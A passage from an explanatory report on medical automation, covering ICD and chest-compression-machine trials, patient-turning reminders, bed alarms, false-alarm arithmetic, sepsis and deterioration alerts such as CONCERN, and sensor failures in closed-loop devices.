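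The sequence usually takes 10 to 20 seconds. A nurse at the bedside could spend that long recognising the arrest and calling for help, and would still have to fetch a defibrillator, stick its pads to the chest and wait for it to charge. Hospitals commonly aim to give the first shock within two minutes. An ambulance usually takes several minutes to arrive, and without chest compressions the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% for each minute of delay. Many people with an ICD would be at home when their heart stopped, perhaps asleep or alone.

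### Trials that counted deaths

The MADIT-II trial enrolled 1,232 heart attack survivors whose ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, was 30% or less. In a healthy heart it is more than half. Moss, Zareba and colleagues (2002), in *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction*, report that 14.2% of patients given an implantable defibrillator (ICD) died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those given only the usual drugs. That is about one fewer death for every 18 people given an ICD. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying at any given moment, was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.93). The team stopped the trial once the benefit passed a preset limit, which tends to make the measured benefit somewhat too large.

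A larger trial, SCD-HeFT, followed 2,521 people with heart failure and an ejection fraction of 35% or less for nearly four years. *Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (2005) reports that 22% died with an implantable defibrillator (ICD), 29% with a placebo and 28% with amiodarone, a drug that steadies the heart's rhythm. After five years, the ICD had lowered the death rate by 7.2 percentage points. The American College of Cardiology's *Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure Trial* adds that the benefit may have faded after six years, but by then more than half of the patients in the other groups had received an ICD, which would have made the groups more alike.

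Neither trial compared the ICD with a caregiver standing by to give the same shock. Without the ICD, most of these patients would have had to wait for help, so the device had far more room to improve on ordinary care than the automatic ventilator did in ACTiVE.

ICDs also caused problems in MADIT-II. Surgeons had to correct 13 faulty wires and treat five infections among the 742 patients in the device group. More of these patients went into hospital with heart failure (19.9%, against 14.9% on drugs alone), although chance could explain the difference. Moss and colleagues point out that people saved from a fatal rhythm live longer and so have more time to develop heart failure. Another possible cause is damage from the treatment itself.

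### Making the device wait

Doctors once set ICDs to act almost immediately. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* describes the reasoning: fast treatment seemed necessary to prevent sudden death, and needless shocks seemed an acceptable price. The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) tested this in 1,500 people receiving their first device, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of three groups of settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) gives the settings and results:

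| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Needless shocks | 31 | 14 | 15 |
| Needless pacing | 104 | 20 | 25 |
| Pacing for a true ventricular rhythm | 111 | 38 | 20 |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1 (reference) | 0.45 | 0.56 |

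The risk of a first needless treatment fell by more than three-quarters with either new setting. Pacing for true ventricular rhythms also fell steeply, which suggests that many of the episodes treated within seconds under conventional settings were correctly identified but would have ended harmlessly without treatment.

The fall in deaths is less certain. Only 71 people died in the whole trial, and the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.85 for the high-rate setting and from 0.30 to 1.02 for the delayed setting, so the latter just includes no effect. Researchers also don't know why fewer people died. Shocks can weaken heart muscle, but the number of shocks fell much less than the amount of pacing. The American College of Cardiology suggests that needless pacing may be more dangerous than doctors had assumed, though MADIT-RIT could not separate the effects of pacing from those of shocks.

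Waiting could also leave patients unconscious for longer. Fainting was not significantly more common with either new setting, but for the high-rate setting the data are consistent with anything from 29% less to about two and a half times as much. The ADVANCE III trial is somewhat reassuring. It compared the 18-of-24 rule with one requiring 30 of the last 40 beats to be fast, and the longer rule reduced needless shocks without more fainting. At 240 beats a minute, the longer rule adds at least three seconds to detection.

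A simple inequality shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the rhythm is dangerous and will not stop by itself, *s* the harm of a needless shock, and *d* the extra harm of delay when the danger is real. Waiting is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × s > p × d

If a needless shock did ten times as much harm as the delay, waiting would be better unless the device was at least 91% certain that a shock was needed. At 180 beats a minute, many patients are still conscious and the rhythm may well be harmless, so the probability that a shock is needed (*p*) and the harm from delaying it (*d*) are both low. At 250, both are much higher. In the delayed settings in MADIT-RIT, the wait accordingly falls from a minute to 2.5 seconds as the heart rate rises.

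Speed therefore helps only if the decision to treat is right. In an editorial quoted in Stuart's *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, but judged that patients would do better overall.

### What shocks do to patients

A shock from an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) comes without warning and is painful for someone who is awake. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that modern settings have cut the share of patients who receive a needless shock within four years to about 7%. Needless shocks can cause anxiety and occasionally trigger the rhythms the device is meant to stop. Surveys often find marked anxiety in about one in five people with an ICD, and it is more common among those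 who have had shocks. Serious heart disease is also frightening in itself, and people who receive shocks tend to have sicker hearts, so it is hard to measure how much of their distress comes from the shocks.

Fewer shocks should reduce patients' fear, but waiting too long to deliver a shock can also damage their confidence, because someone who blacks out before treatment may be injured in the fall and afterwards be afraid to go out alone. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting patients confirm or stop a coming shock through a phone app. A patient who can respond to the app still has blood reaching the brain, a decisive "broken-leg" fact that a device relying mainly on heart rate lacks. The proposal is only a concept, and a safe version would have to deliver the shock if the patient did not respond.

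### Who still benefits from an ICD

Heart drugs have improved since MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT, but doctors still generally recommend a preventive ICD only if the ejection fraction stays at 35% or below despite treatment. Many sudden deaths happen in people whose hearts pump somewhat better than that. Two recent trials aimed to identify which of these people would benefit from an ICD.

The American College of Cardiology's *REFINE-ICD* (2025) describes a trial of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) in 597 heart attack survivors with an ejection fraction of 36–50% and abnormal electrical signals from the heart. ICDs did not reduce deaths. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Hot Line 3 REFINE ICD*, 2.6% of the ICD group and 3.8% of the control group died suddenly, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nearly half of all deaths had causes outside the heart, which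 an ICD cannot prevent.

The CMR GUIDE trial used magnetic resonance scans to select 353 people with scarred hearts and the same range of ejection fractions. Half received an ICD and half an implanted recorder that could not treat them. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that 7.8% of the ICD group and 9.2% of the recorder group died suddenly or had a ventricular rhythm that caused fainting or a large drop in blood pressure. The hazard ratio was 0.76 (interval 0.37 to 1.58), so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

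That combined outcome may be a poor test of an ICD. A device that works as intended can turn a sudden death into a treated arrhythmia, and the outcome counts both equally. In the American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE* (2026), three people with an ICD died suddenly, compared with ten with a recorder, while twelve people with an ICD and six with a recorder had serious arrhythmias. But total deaths were similar in the two groups, and thirteen sudden deaths are too few to be conclusive.

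People under 70 appeared to benefit from the ICD, while older people did not. This is plausible because younger patients are less likely to die of something else first (HCPLive, 2026). However, the finding comes from a subgroup of an already small trial, and a larger trial would have to confirm it.

It is harder to tell whether better drugs have made ICDs less useful for people with weaker hearts. *Contemporary trends and outcomes in European ICD recipients* found that, among 2,184 people, the share needing treatment from their device within five years fell from 35.7% for implants in 2002–05 to 20.2% for those in 2014–17. Ventricular tachycardia accounted for the fall, while ventricular fibrillation stayed about as rare as before. Better drugs could explain this pattern, but so could devices set to wait longer before treating.

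Neves, Portugal and colleagues (2026), in *Appropriate ICD Therapies in Primary Prevention*, kept the settings the same and found no such fall. They compared 117 patients at a Lisbon hospital from before the newest heart failure drugs came into routine use with 117 from afterwards. Within three years, 14.6% of the earlier group and 23.0% of the later group needed treatment from their ICD, a difference that chance could explain. Many in the later group did not take the new drugs, and those whose hearts stayed weak despite treatment may have been unusually ill. Counting treatments also overstates lives saved, as MADIT-RIT showed.

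The PROFID EHRA trial may provide a direct answer. *PRevention of sudden cardiac death aFter myocardial infarction by defibrillator implantation*, by Dagres, Gale and colleagues, describes the trial's design. It tests whether modern drugs alone are no worse than the same drugs plus an ICD for heart attack survivors with a weak heart. The trial's registry entry, *Prevention Of Sudden Cardiac Death After Myocardial Infarction by Defibrillator Implantation*, lists an estimated completion date of April 2027.

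### Compressions by machine

Chest compressions keep some blood flowing to the brain and heart muscle until a shock or other treatment can work, but they do not usually restart the heart themselves. Rescuers aim to push at least 5 centimetres deep, 100 to 120 times a minute, and let the chest rise fully each time. Even trained people tire within minutes, so team members swap every two minutes. Few can keep up good compressions in a moving ambulance.

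Chest compression machines do not tire, and they free a rescuer to do something else. *Automated Chest Compression Devices*, a Canadian review, describes some models that tighten a wide band around the chest and others that drive a piston against the breastbone. If good compressions save lives and machines deliver them more steadily than people do, it seemed almost certain that machines would save more people.

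Three large trials tested chest compression machines in people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. CIRC compared a band machine with manual compressions in 4,231 patients. LINC tested a piston machine in more than 2,500 patients, and PARAMEDIC tested one in 4,471.

| Trial | Outcome | Machine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRC | Left hospital alive | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| LINC | Alive without severe disability at six months | 8.5% | 7.6% |
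| PARAMEDIC | Alive at 30 days | 6% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the gap in CIRC disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients. A fourth trial, with 767 patients, stopped early because fewer people in the machine group were leaving hospital with good brain function. Some much smaller trials, including one of 150 patients in hospital, found better survival with a machine.

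PARAMEDIC gives the clearest hint of harm among the three largest trials. ILCOR's *Should Load-distributing band device vs. manual CPR be used for OHCA?* reports that, after adjustment, the odds of being alive at three months with good brain function were 28% lower with the machine (interval 1% to 48% lower). Without adjustment, the interval just included no difference. About 40% of patients in PARAMEDIC's machine group never received machine compressions, which would have made any effect, good or bad, look smaller.

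### Why steadier compressions did not save more people

To fit the machine, rescuers have to pause compressions while they slide a board or band under the patient and position the rest of the device, and blood flow stops during the pause. A 30-second pause would take up a quarter of a two-minute cycle. The machine's compressions would have to be considerably better than manual ones to make up for it, and a well-drilled team working by hand may leave little room for improvement.

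Fitting the machine can also delay the first shock. In PARAMEDIC, patients whose first recorded rhythm was treatable with a shock were less likely to be alive at 30 days if they had been assigned to the machine. These patients have the best chance of survival and the most to lose from delay. The finding comes from only part of the trial, but it is plausible because compressions only sustain the patient until a shock can end the fatal rhythm. Rescuers can avoid the delay by giving any needed shock before they bring out the machine.

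Injuries are a weaker explanation. *Automated Chest Compression Devices* found a possible increase in injuries with machines, but nine of the eleven studies in its main safety source looked only at people who had died. The randomised trials that compared injuries found no difference between machine and manual compressions. A badly placed machine can still damage internal organs, so crews need training.

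A further reason is that someone is usually already compressing the chest when the machine arrives. An ICD gives a shock that nobody could give in time, whereas a compression machine takes over from a rescuer and may do the job only slightly better. In many patients, the heart has also been stopped too long for any kind of compression to save them.

In *2025 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations*, Drennan, Berg and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 trials of chest compression machines for the committee (ILCOR), whose reviews inform resuscitation guidelines worldwide. They judged the trials too different to pool and advised against routine use of the machines in or out of hospital. They rated the evidence as low certainty outside hospital and very low inside it. They also found too little evidence to advise services that already use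 the machines routinely to stop. Flint (2025) reports in *AHA vs. Mechanical CPR Devices in Cardiac Arrest* that the American Heart Association took a similar position in its 2025 guidelines.

Both bodies make exceptions where good manual compressions are impractical or would endanger the rescuer, as in a moving ambulance. Drennan and colleagues add procedures in which a rescuer's hands would get in the way, such as opening a blocked heart artery or connecting the patient to a heart-lung machine. These exceptions rest on expert opinion, not on trials showing better survival. A two-person crew facing a long drive to hospital may have the most reason to use a machine, but *Automated Chest Compression Devices* found no results specific to rural or remote services.

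## Reminders, alarms and risk scores that prompt staff

Prompts, which leave the action to staff, have had very different results in trials. Reminders to turn patients probably prevent bedsores, while bed alarms have not reduced falls. Some risk scores seem to have saved lives, but others mostly produce false alarms. The value of a prompt depends largely on how often it is right and whether it arrives in time for staff to do something useful.

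### Turning patients to prevent bedsores

A bedsore, or pressure injury, forms where a person's weight presses the skin over a bone against a mattress or chair, typically at the tailbone, hips or heels. Cochrane's *How often should a patient's position be changed* explains that the pressure reduces blood flow until the skin and the tissue under it break down. Healthy people shift in their sleep before this happens, but sedated or paralysed patients can't, so nurses turn them to let blood return to the area. According to *Wearable devices for patient monitoring in the intensive care unit*, the standard in intensive care is a turn of at least 20 degrees every two hours.

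Nurses often miss these turns. *Pressure Injury Prevention Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018) reports position-sensor data from 555 patients in two Californian intensive care units. The nurses could not see the data. Care met the two-hour turning standard 54% of the time overall and 46% at night. Only 39% of turns reached 20 degrees, and patients spent 72% of the time on their backs.

One reason is that turning an unconscious adult is heavy work. Care met the standard 57% of the time for women but only 43% for men with a body mass index above 30. The paper, co-written by staff of the sensor's manufacturer, suggests that a nurse can turn a small patient alone but has to wait for help with a large one. Nurses may also hesitate to turn patients with unstable blood pressure for fear of destabilising them.

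These 555 patients came from the comparison group of the LS-HAPI trial, which randomly assigned 1,312 patients in the two units. Everyone wore the sensor. For half of them, a screen also showed nurses which patients were due for a turn, and the countdown to a patient's next turn restarted if the patient moved far enough unaided. Nurses for the other half relied on their own judgement and ordinary aids such as a paper turning clock by the bed. Five of the 659 patients with reminders developed a bedsore (under 1%), compared with 15 of the 653 without (2.3%), a difference of about one patient in 65.

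The reminders raised the share of time that met the standard from 54% to 67%. Time outside the standard fell by just over a quarter, from 46% to 33%, yet bedsores fell by two-thirds. If every overdue hour did equal harm, the two reductions should be similar. The reminders may have prevented mainly the longest gaps, which probably do the most damage. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit, since there were only 20 bedsores in the trial. The odds ratio was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.90, so the reduction could be as small as about 10%. Nurses who saw the reminders did not turn patients further or keep them in the new position for longer.

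Reviewers disagree about how far to trust this result. *Repositioning for pressure injury prevention in adults*, the 2026 Cochrane review by Latimer, Chaboyer and colleagues, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. The panel behind the International Guideline on pressure injuries pooled LS-HAPI with two non-randomised studies and rated the certainty as very low. It noted that more than 60% of LS-HAPI's patients were at little or no risk of bedsores. The trial therefore gives less information about people who cannot move at all, who need turning most.

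### Why reminders can help when nobody knows the best interval

Little evidence supports the two-hour standard. Latimer and colleagues found 11 trials of repositioning, with 4,462 participants. Four of the trials compared turning every two hours with turning every four, and the risk of a bedsore was about the same (risk ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.39). Comparisons of other intervals were even less precise, and they rate all of this evidence as very uncertain. Longer intervals save work, and in one nursing home trial, turning residents every four hours instead of every two cost 16.74 Canadian dollars less per person per day.

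The TEAM-UP trial tested turning residents every two, three or four hours in nine American nursing homes, with three homes on each schedule. All the residents in the analysis wore sensors that showed staff when to turn them. *Effect of Varying Repositioning Frequency on Pressure Injury Prevention* (2022) reports that none of the 992 residents developed a bedsore in four weeks, compared with 5.24% in a 12-month baseline period. Staff kept to the four-hour schedule 95% of the time, the three-hour schedule 90% and the two-hour schedule 80%.

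No one in any group developed a bedsore, so TEAM-UP's results cannot be used to rank the intervals. If each group had about 330 residents, zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% over four weeks, or higher after allowing for similarities between residents of the same home. The fall from 5.24% does not show that the sensors worked either, because the baseline period was much longer and the trial left out residents at the most severe risk. Everyone also had a thick foam mattress, which spreads a person's weight and may make longer intervals safe.

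The findings of LS-HAPI and the Cochrane review are compatible, because patients are not always turned on schedule. Suppose skin damage begins after five hours in one position. Nurses turn one patient every two hours, except on one busy night when nobody comes for seven hours. They turn another patient every four hours without fail. The first patient gets about nine turns that day and the second gets six, but only the first is harmed. A reminder would prevent the seven-hour gap, whichever schedule is better.

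Missed turns also make it harder for a trial to find the best interval. If nurses meet a two-hour schedule only about half the time, many patients in the two-hour group will wait three or four hours between turns, and their results will resemble those of the four-hour group.

A reminder can also save effort by sending nurses to the patients who have not moved. The International Guideline panel cites a nursing home study in which staff seemed to spend less time turning residents once sensors showed who needed it, though nobody formally measured the time. The panel also warns that a sensor on the trunk does not monitor the heels. Staff who rely on the screen could overlook the heels because the machine did not flag a problem there, which is an example of automation bias. None of the studies found more heel sores with sensors.

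### Alarms when a patient gets up

Bed and chair alarms, which usually use a pressure pad, alert a nurse when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. GeriPal's *Bed alarms in hospitalized patients* describes a trial by Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) on 16 wards of a Memphis hospital. Staff on eight wards were trained and strongly encouraged to use the alarms, while the other eight wards had alarms available but nobody promoted them. Alarm use rose to 64 days per 1,000 patient-days in the first group, compared with about 2 in the second. Among more than 27,000 patients, fall rates changed by about the same amount in both groups (ratio 1.09, interval 0.85 to 1.53).

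Even on the wards that promoted alarms, patients had one only about 6% of the time, so the overall fall rate is an insensitive measure of how alarms affect the patients who have them. If those patients accounted for a fifth of all falls and the alarms prevented half of those falls, the ward's fall rate would drop by 10%, which the trial could not have detected.

Later evidence is no more encouraging. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* cites a pooled estimate from two trials that alarms reduced the risk of falling by 7%, with an interval from a 62% reduction to more than double the risk. It also describes a trial of a newer wireless alarm in which the odds of falling were 54% higher with the alarm, though chance could explain the difference.

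In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when hospitals take alarms away. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual alarms, then switched in random order to using fewer or none. Hospital managers and clinicians had agreed beforehand that alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days, compared with a usual rate of about 10.

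After adjustment, wards that reduced alarms had 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper limit just under 2. Wards that removed them had 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68. Reducing alarms therefore narrowly passed the managers' test, while removing them might cause more falls than the managers would accept. Many wards did not keep to the plan. Those meant to have no alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly checks. Patients on those wards were also less likely to have a call bell within reach, which might have increased falls independently of the alarms.

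Time is probably the main obstacle. Pu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. An unsteady person can fall within a few seconds of standing up, whereas turning a patient in bed can wait ten minutes without much harm. A monitoring robot in a care home that could only call for help would have the same problem.

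### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An alarm can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the time it sounds, if the event it looks for is rare. Let *p* be the share of patients who will deteriorate, *s* the share of those patients for whom the alarm sounds, and *f* the share of all other patients for whom it sounds by mistake. Then:

share of alarms that are true = (s × p) / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

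*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* puts the share of hospital patients who deteriorate at up to 5%. Over a five-day stay, that is about 1% a day. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 10 of whom will deteriorate today. An alarm that catches 80% of them and stays silent for 90% of the others will sound for 8 patients who will deteriorate and 99 who won't.

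| Alarm, in 1,000 patients | Patients who will deteriorate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, false for 10% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |
| Catches 60%, false for 2% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 23% |
| Catches 80%, false for 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |

If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the first alarm uses more than 16 hours of staff time a day. A stricter threshold removes most of that work but misses two more patients. The last row shows the original alarm in a group where deterioration is ten times as common, and nearly half of its alarms are true.

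This arithmetic also favours reminders to turn patients. In LS-HAPI, care without the reminders was outside the standard 46% of the time, so nurses rarely saw a reminder for a patient who didn't need turning.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. This is partly reasonable, because 12 out of 13 alerts from the first alarm in the table are false. But the alert for the one patient who needs help sounds the same as the others. The extra glucose alerts that brought no measurable benefit in Wang and colleagues' trial may have contributed to alarm fatigue.

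Better software reduces false alerts but doesn't eliminate them. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which statistical and machine-learning models needed 4.9 alerts to find one deteriorating patient, compared with 7.1 for older scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to check each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk.

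### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save lives. It is easy to miss because its early signs, such as fast breathing or mild confusion, have many other causes. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a widely used sepsis model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent test in which the model caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients with sepsis, that means 67 missed cases and about 240 false alerts.

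Clinicians had already recognised sepsis in some of the patients the model flagged. Researchers often score such models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Epic's model scored 0.62 in a test that included some predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis, and 0.47 without those predictions. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and treatment, the record of those orders can raise the patient's predicted risk. A model may then look accurate while adding nothing to what the doctor already knows. Epic points to other studies that found better outcomes with its model, and has since released a second version.

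Newer models have similar problems. Wong and colleagues tested one across four US health systems in 2026. It ranked patients better, but staff received many alerts, most of them still false, and results varied widely between hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that another model gave some advance warning of sepsis, but its false alarms could limit its use.

An alert's accuracy matters less than whether it helps patients, which few studies measure. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care examined the alerts' effects in practice as well as their accuracy.

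In trials, alerts have generally led to slightly earlier treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of sepsis patients with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In a trial of 598 emergency patients at another hospital, an alert that also went to a pharmacist cut the wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, because a specific person had the job of getting the drug to the patient.

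The SCREEN trial found fewer deaths with a much simpler alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 45 Saudi wards with 60,000 patients adopted it at different times, in random order, between 2019 and 2021. The alert used no machine learning and went to the patient's nurse and doctor when at least two of three signs were present: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Staff received training and were expected to acknowledge each alert. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% less common with the alerts. The Covid-19 pandemic began partway through, which complicates comparisons between earlier and later months, but the staggered start let the researchers compare wards with and without alerts in the same month.

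Other reports of lives saved are harder to interpret. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert used in five hospitals, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. For example, patients with several illnesses and unclear symptoms may wait longer for a response than those with obvious sepsis, and may be more likely to die however quickly staff respond.

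*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a different kind of prompt. Doctors received feedback, which a large language model generated from patients' records, on how well their sepsis care had met the US national standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with this feedback and 70.1% without it, but that deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect on deaths.

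### Sending help automatically

Some scores predict deterioration of any kind, not only sepsis. The Epic Deterioration Index combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age every 15 minutes. At RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, the system automatically alerts the rapid response team, critical care staff who can go to any ward, when a patient reaches the highest risk level. A bedside nurse no longer has to decide whether to call the team.

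*RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The team came during 25.3% of their hospital stays before the change and 37.5% after it. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The index seems to work better here than the sepsis model did elsewhere, partly because the hospitals acted only on the highest scores. Nearly one in five of these patients died even after the change, so a visit was much less likely to be wasted.

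However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and staffing, treatments and the mix of patients may also have changed. The evidence therefore does not establish the headline's claim that the system cut deaths. Cheng (2026) more cautiously describes an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. In South Korea, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) plan to test a related idea in a randomised trial, introducing cardiac arrest prediction software to hospitals in stages (*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*).

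### Nurses' worry as evidence

A nurse may notice that a patient looks paler or is slightly slower to answer before any vital sign is abnormal. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is reason enough to act before vital signs change. But nurses often record such concerns in comments that few colleagues read.

A worried nurse checks the patient more often, sometimes at unusual hours, and writes more. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses this behaviour as its signal. Sarah Rossetti, who led the project at Columbia University, explains in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026) that routine entries are of little use because nurses make them for everyone. The model instead detects departures from the routine. For example, if a nurse has measured a patient's blood pressure five times since midnight, the extra measurements are a warning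 sign even if the blood pressure is normal. Every hour, the model rates each patient's risk as low, medium or high, and doctors and nurses can all see the rating.

Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned half of 74 hospital units to use CONCERN in a trial of 60,893 patients between 2020 and 2022. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients in the CONCERN units had a more than 35% lower risk of death, and their average stay was more than half a day shorter. They were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care.

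This is a large effect for software that only displays a colour-coded score, and it needs confirmation elsewhere. The researchers randomised units, not patients, in four hospitals, and staff knew which units had the score. The trial left out patients who had decided against resuscitation, so it does not show how the system would perform in many of the frailest people. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

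Earlier transfer to intensive care could explain the fall in deaths. Rossetti examined 54 patients whose score had risen in the 48 hours before an unplanned transfer, and found that the odds of death were 28% higher for each hour between the rise and the transfer. At that rate, a 12-hour delay would multiply the odds by about 19, which is hard to believe. The sample is tiny, and the patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways. If earlier transfer is the reason, the benefit also depends on having free intensive care beds. The physician Peter Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

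CONCERN and Epic's sepsis model may both depend on what clinicians already suspect, but they use it at different points. A sepsis alert triggered by a doctor's order for tests comes after the doctor has begun to act, whereas CONCERN can pass on a nurse's unease while the rest of the team is still unaware of it. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) used a similar source in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, training models on the content and frequency of pager messages between clinicians.

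Nurses have sometimes done better than a monitor that doesn't use what they know. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California gave patients on a bone marrow transplant unit the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the really sick patients much sooner. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The pilot was not a controlled comparison, and Beebe was a union representative who had questioned the device before it arrived, but the hospital's decision supports her account.

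When an elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure, a sepsis alert led the nurse in charge to order intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a "broken-leg" fact of the kind Meehl described. Her kidneys might not clear the fluid, and it could fill her lungs, so he refused to give it. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. She may well have been seriously ill, as the alert indicated, but staff treated the alert as an instruction to give the standard treatment.

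Software can also treat a nurse's good decision as a mistake. Rossetti gives the example of a patient who is due insulin but whose meal has not arrived. The nurse holds back the dose and offers crackers. A program finds no record of the dose and recommends giving it, a doctor follows the advice, and the patient's glucose falls to a critical level. Rossetti says designers should never assume from missing data that care was missed.

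CONCERN can detect only the worry that nurses have time to act on and record. On a badly understaffed ward, a patient whom nobody checks might look safe. Rossetti reports that nurses wrote fewer comments about patients whose main language was not English, so the system could be slower to flag them. Hospitals are beginning to use software that listens at the bedside and fills in the chart automatically. If this software makes an entry whenever someone speaks, the number of entries may no longer show which patients the nurses are worried about.

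## How automated treatment goes wrong

A closed-loop system acts on a false reading by itself, often while the patient is asleep, whereas a false sepsis alert does no harm until someone acts on it. A nurse who notices that the patient has a dialysis catheter can refuse to follow the alert. Many failures start with the sensor, but software and batteries also fail, and even a device that is working correctly can hide a worsening illness.

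### Glucose sensors that read too low

In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could give falsely low readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of January 7, 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. Such reports cannot prove that the sensor caused each injury or show what share of users were harmed.

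Suppose a glucose sensor shows 65 mg/dL when the wearer's glucose is 220. The wearer eats something sugary and skips the next insulin dose, so glucose climbs further while the reading still looks low. The high-glucose alarm doesn't sound because it relies on the same sensor. This can eventually lead to ketoacidosis.

The FDA describes people mistakenly eating too much carbohydrate, or missing or delaying insulin, after seeing a false reading. It mentions connected insulin devices only to explain where their users can find the sensor's serial number, and it describes connected use in which "the user manually controls actions for therapy decisions". It doesn't report how many, if any, of the injured people had automated pumps.

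The effect on an automated pump is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. A pump that received the reading of 65 would stop its background insulin and keep it off for as long as the reading stayed low, without anyone making a wrong decision or even being awake. If the pump also based its background rate on recent days, several days of false readings could leave that rate too low for a while after the wearer replaced the sensor.

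Abbott advises people to check with a blood glucose meter when the reading doesn't match their symptoms. Thirst or frequent urination might prompt someone to check during the day, but someone asleep may not notice these symptoms.

### Poor and frozen oxygen signals

The nosebleed in SAVE-O2 AI also began with a bad signal during sleep. The device set the oxygen flow using its own finger sensor, and when the signal deteriorated it raised the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. Oxygen at that rate dries the nose unless it is humidified, and the trial team had recommended no more than 8 litres a minute through an ordinary nasal tube. Critical Care Reviews reports that the team afterwards made humidification compulsory above that flow. Humidification reduces the drying but does not stop the device from raising the flow when the signal is bad. A night at 15 litres a minute could be far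 more dangerous than a nosebleed for a patient with COPD who retains carbon dioxide.

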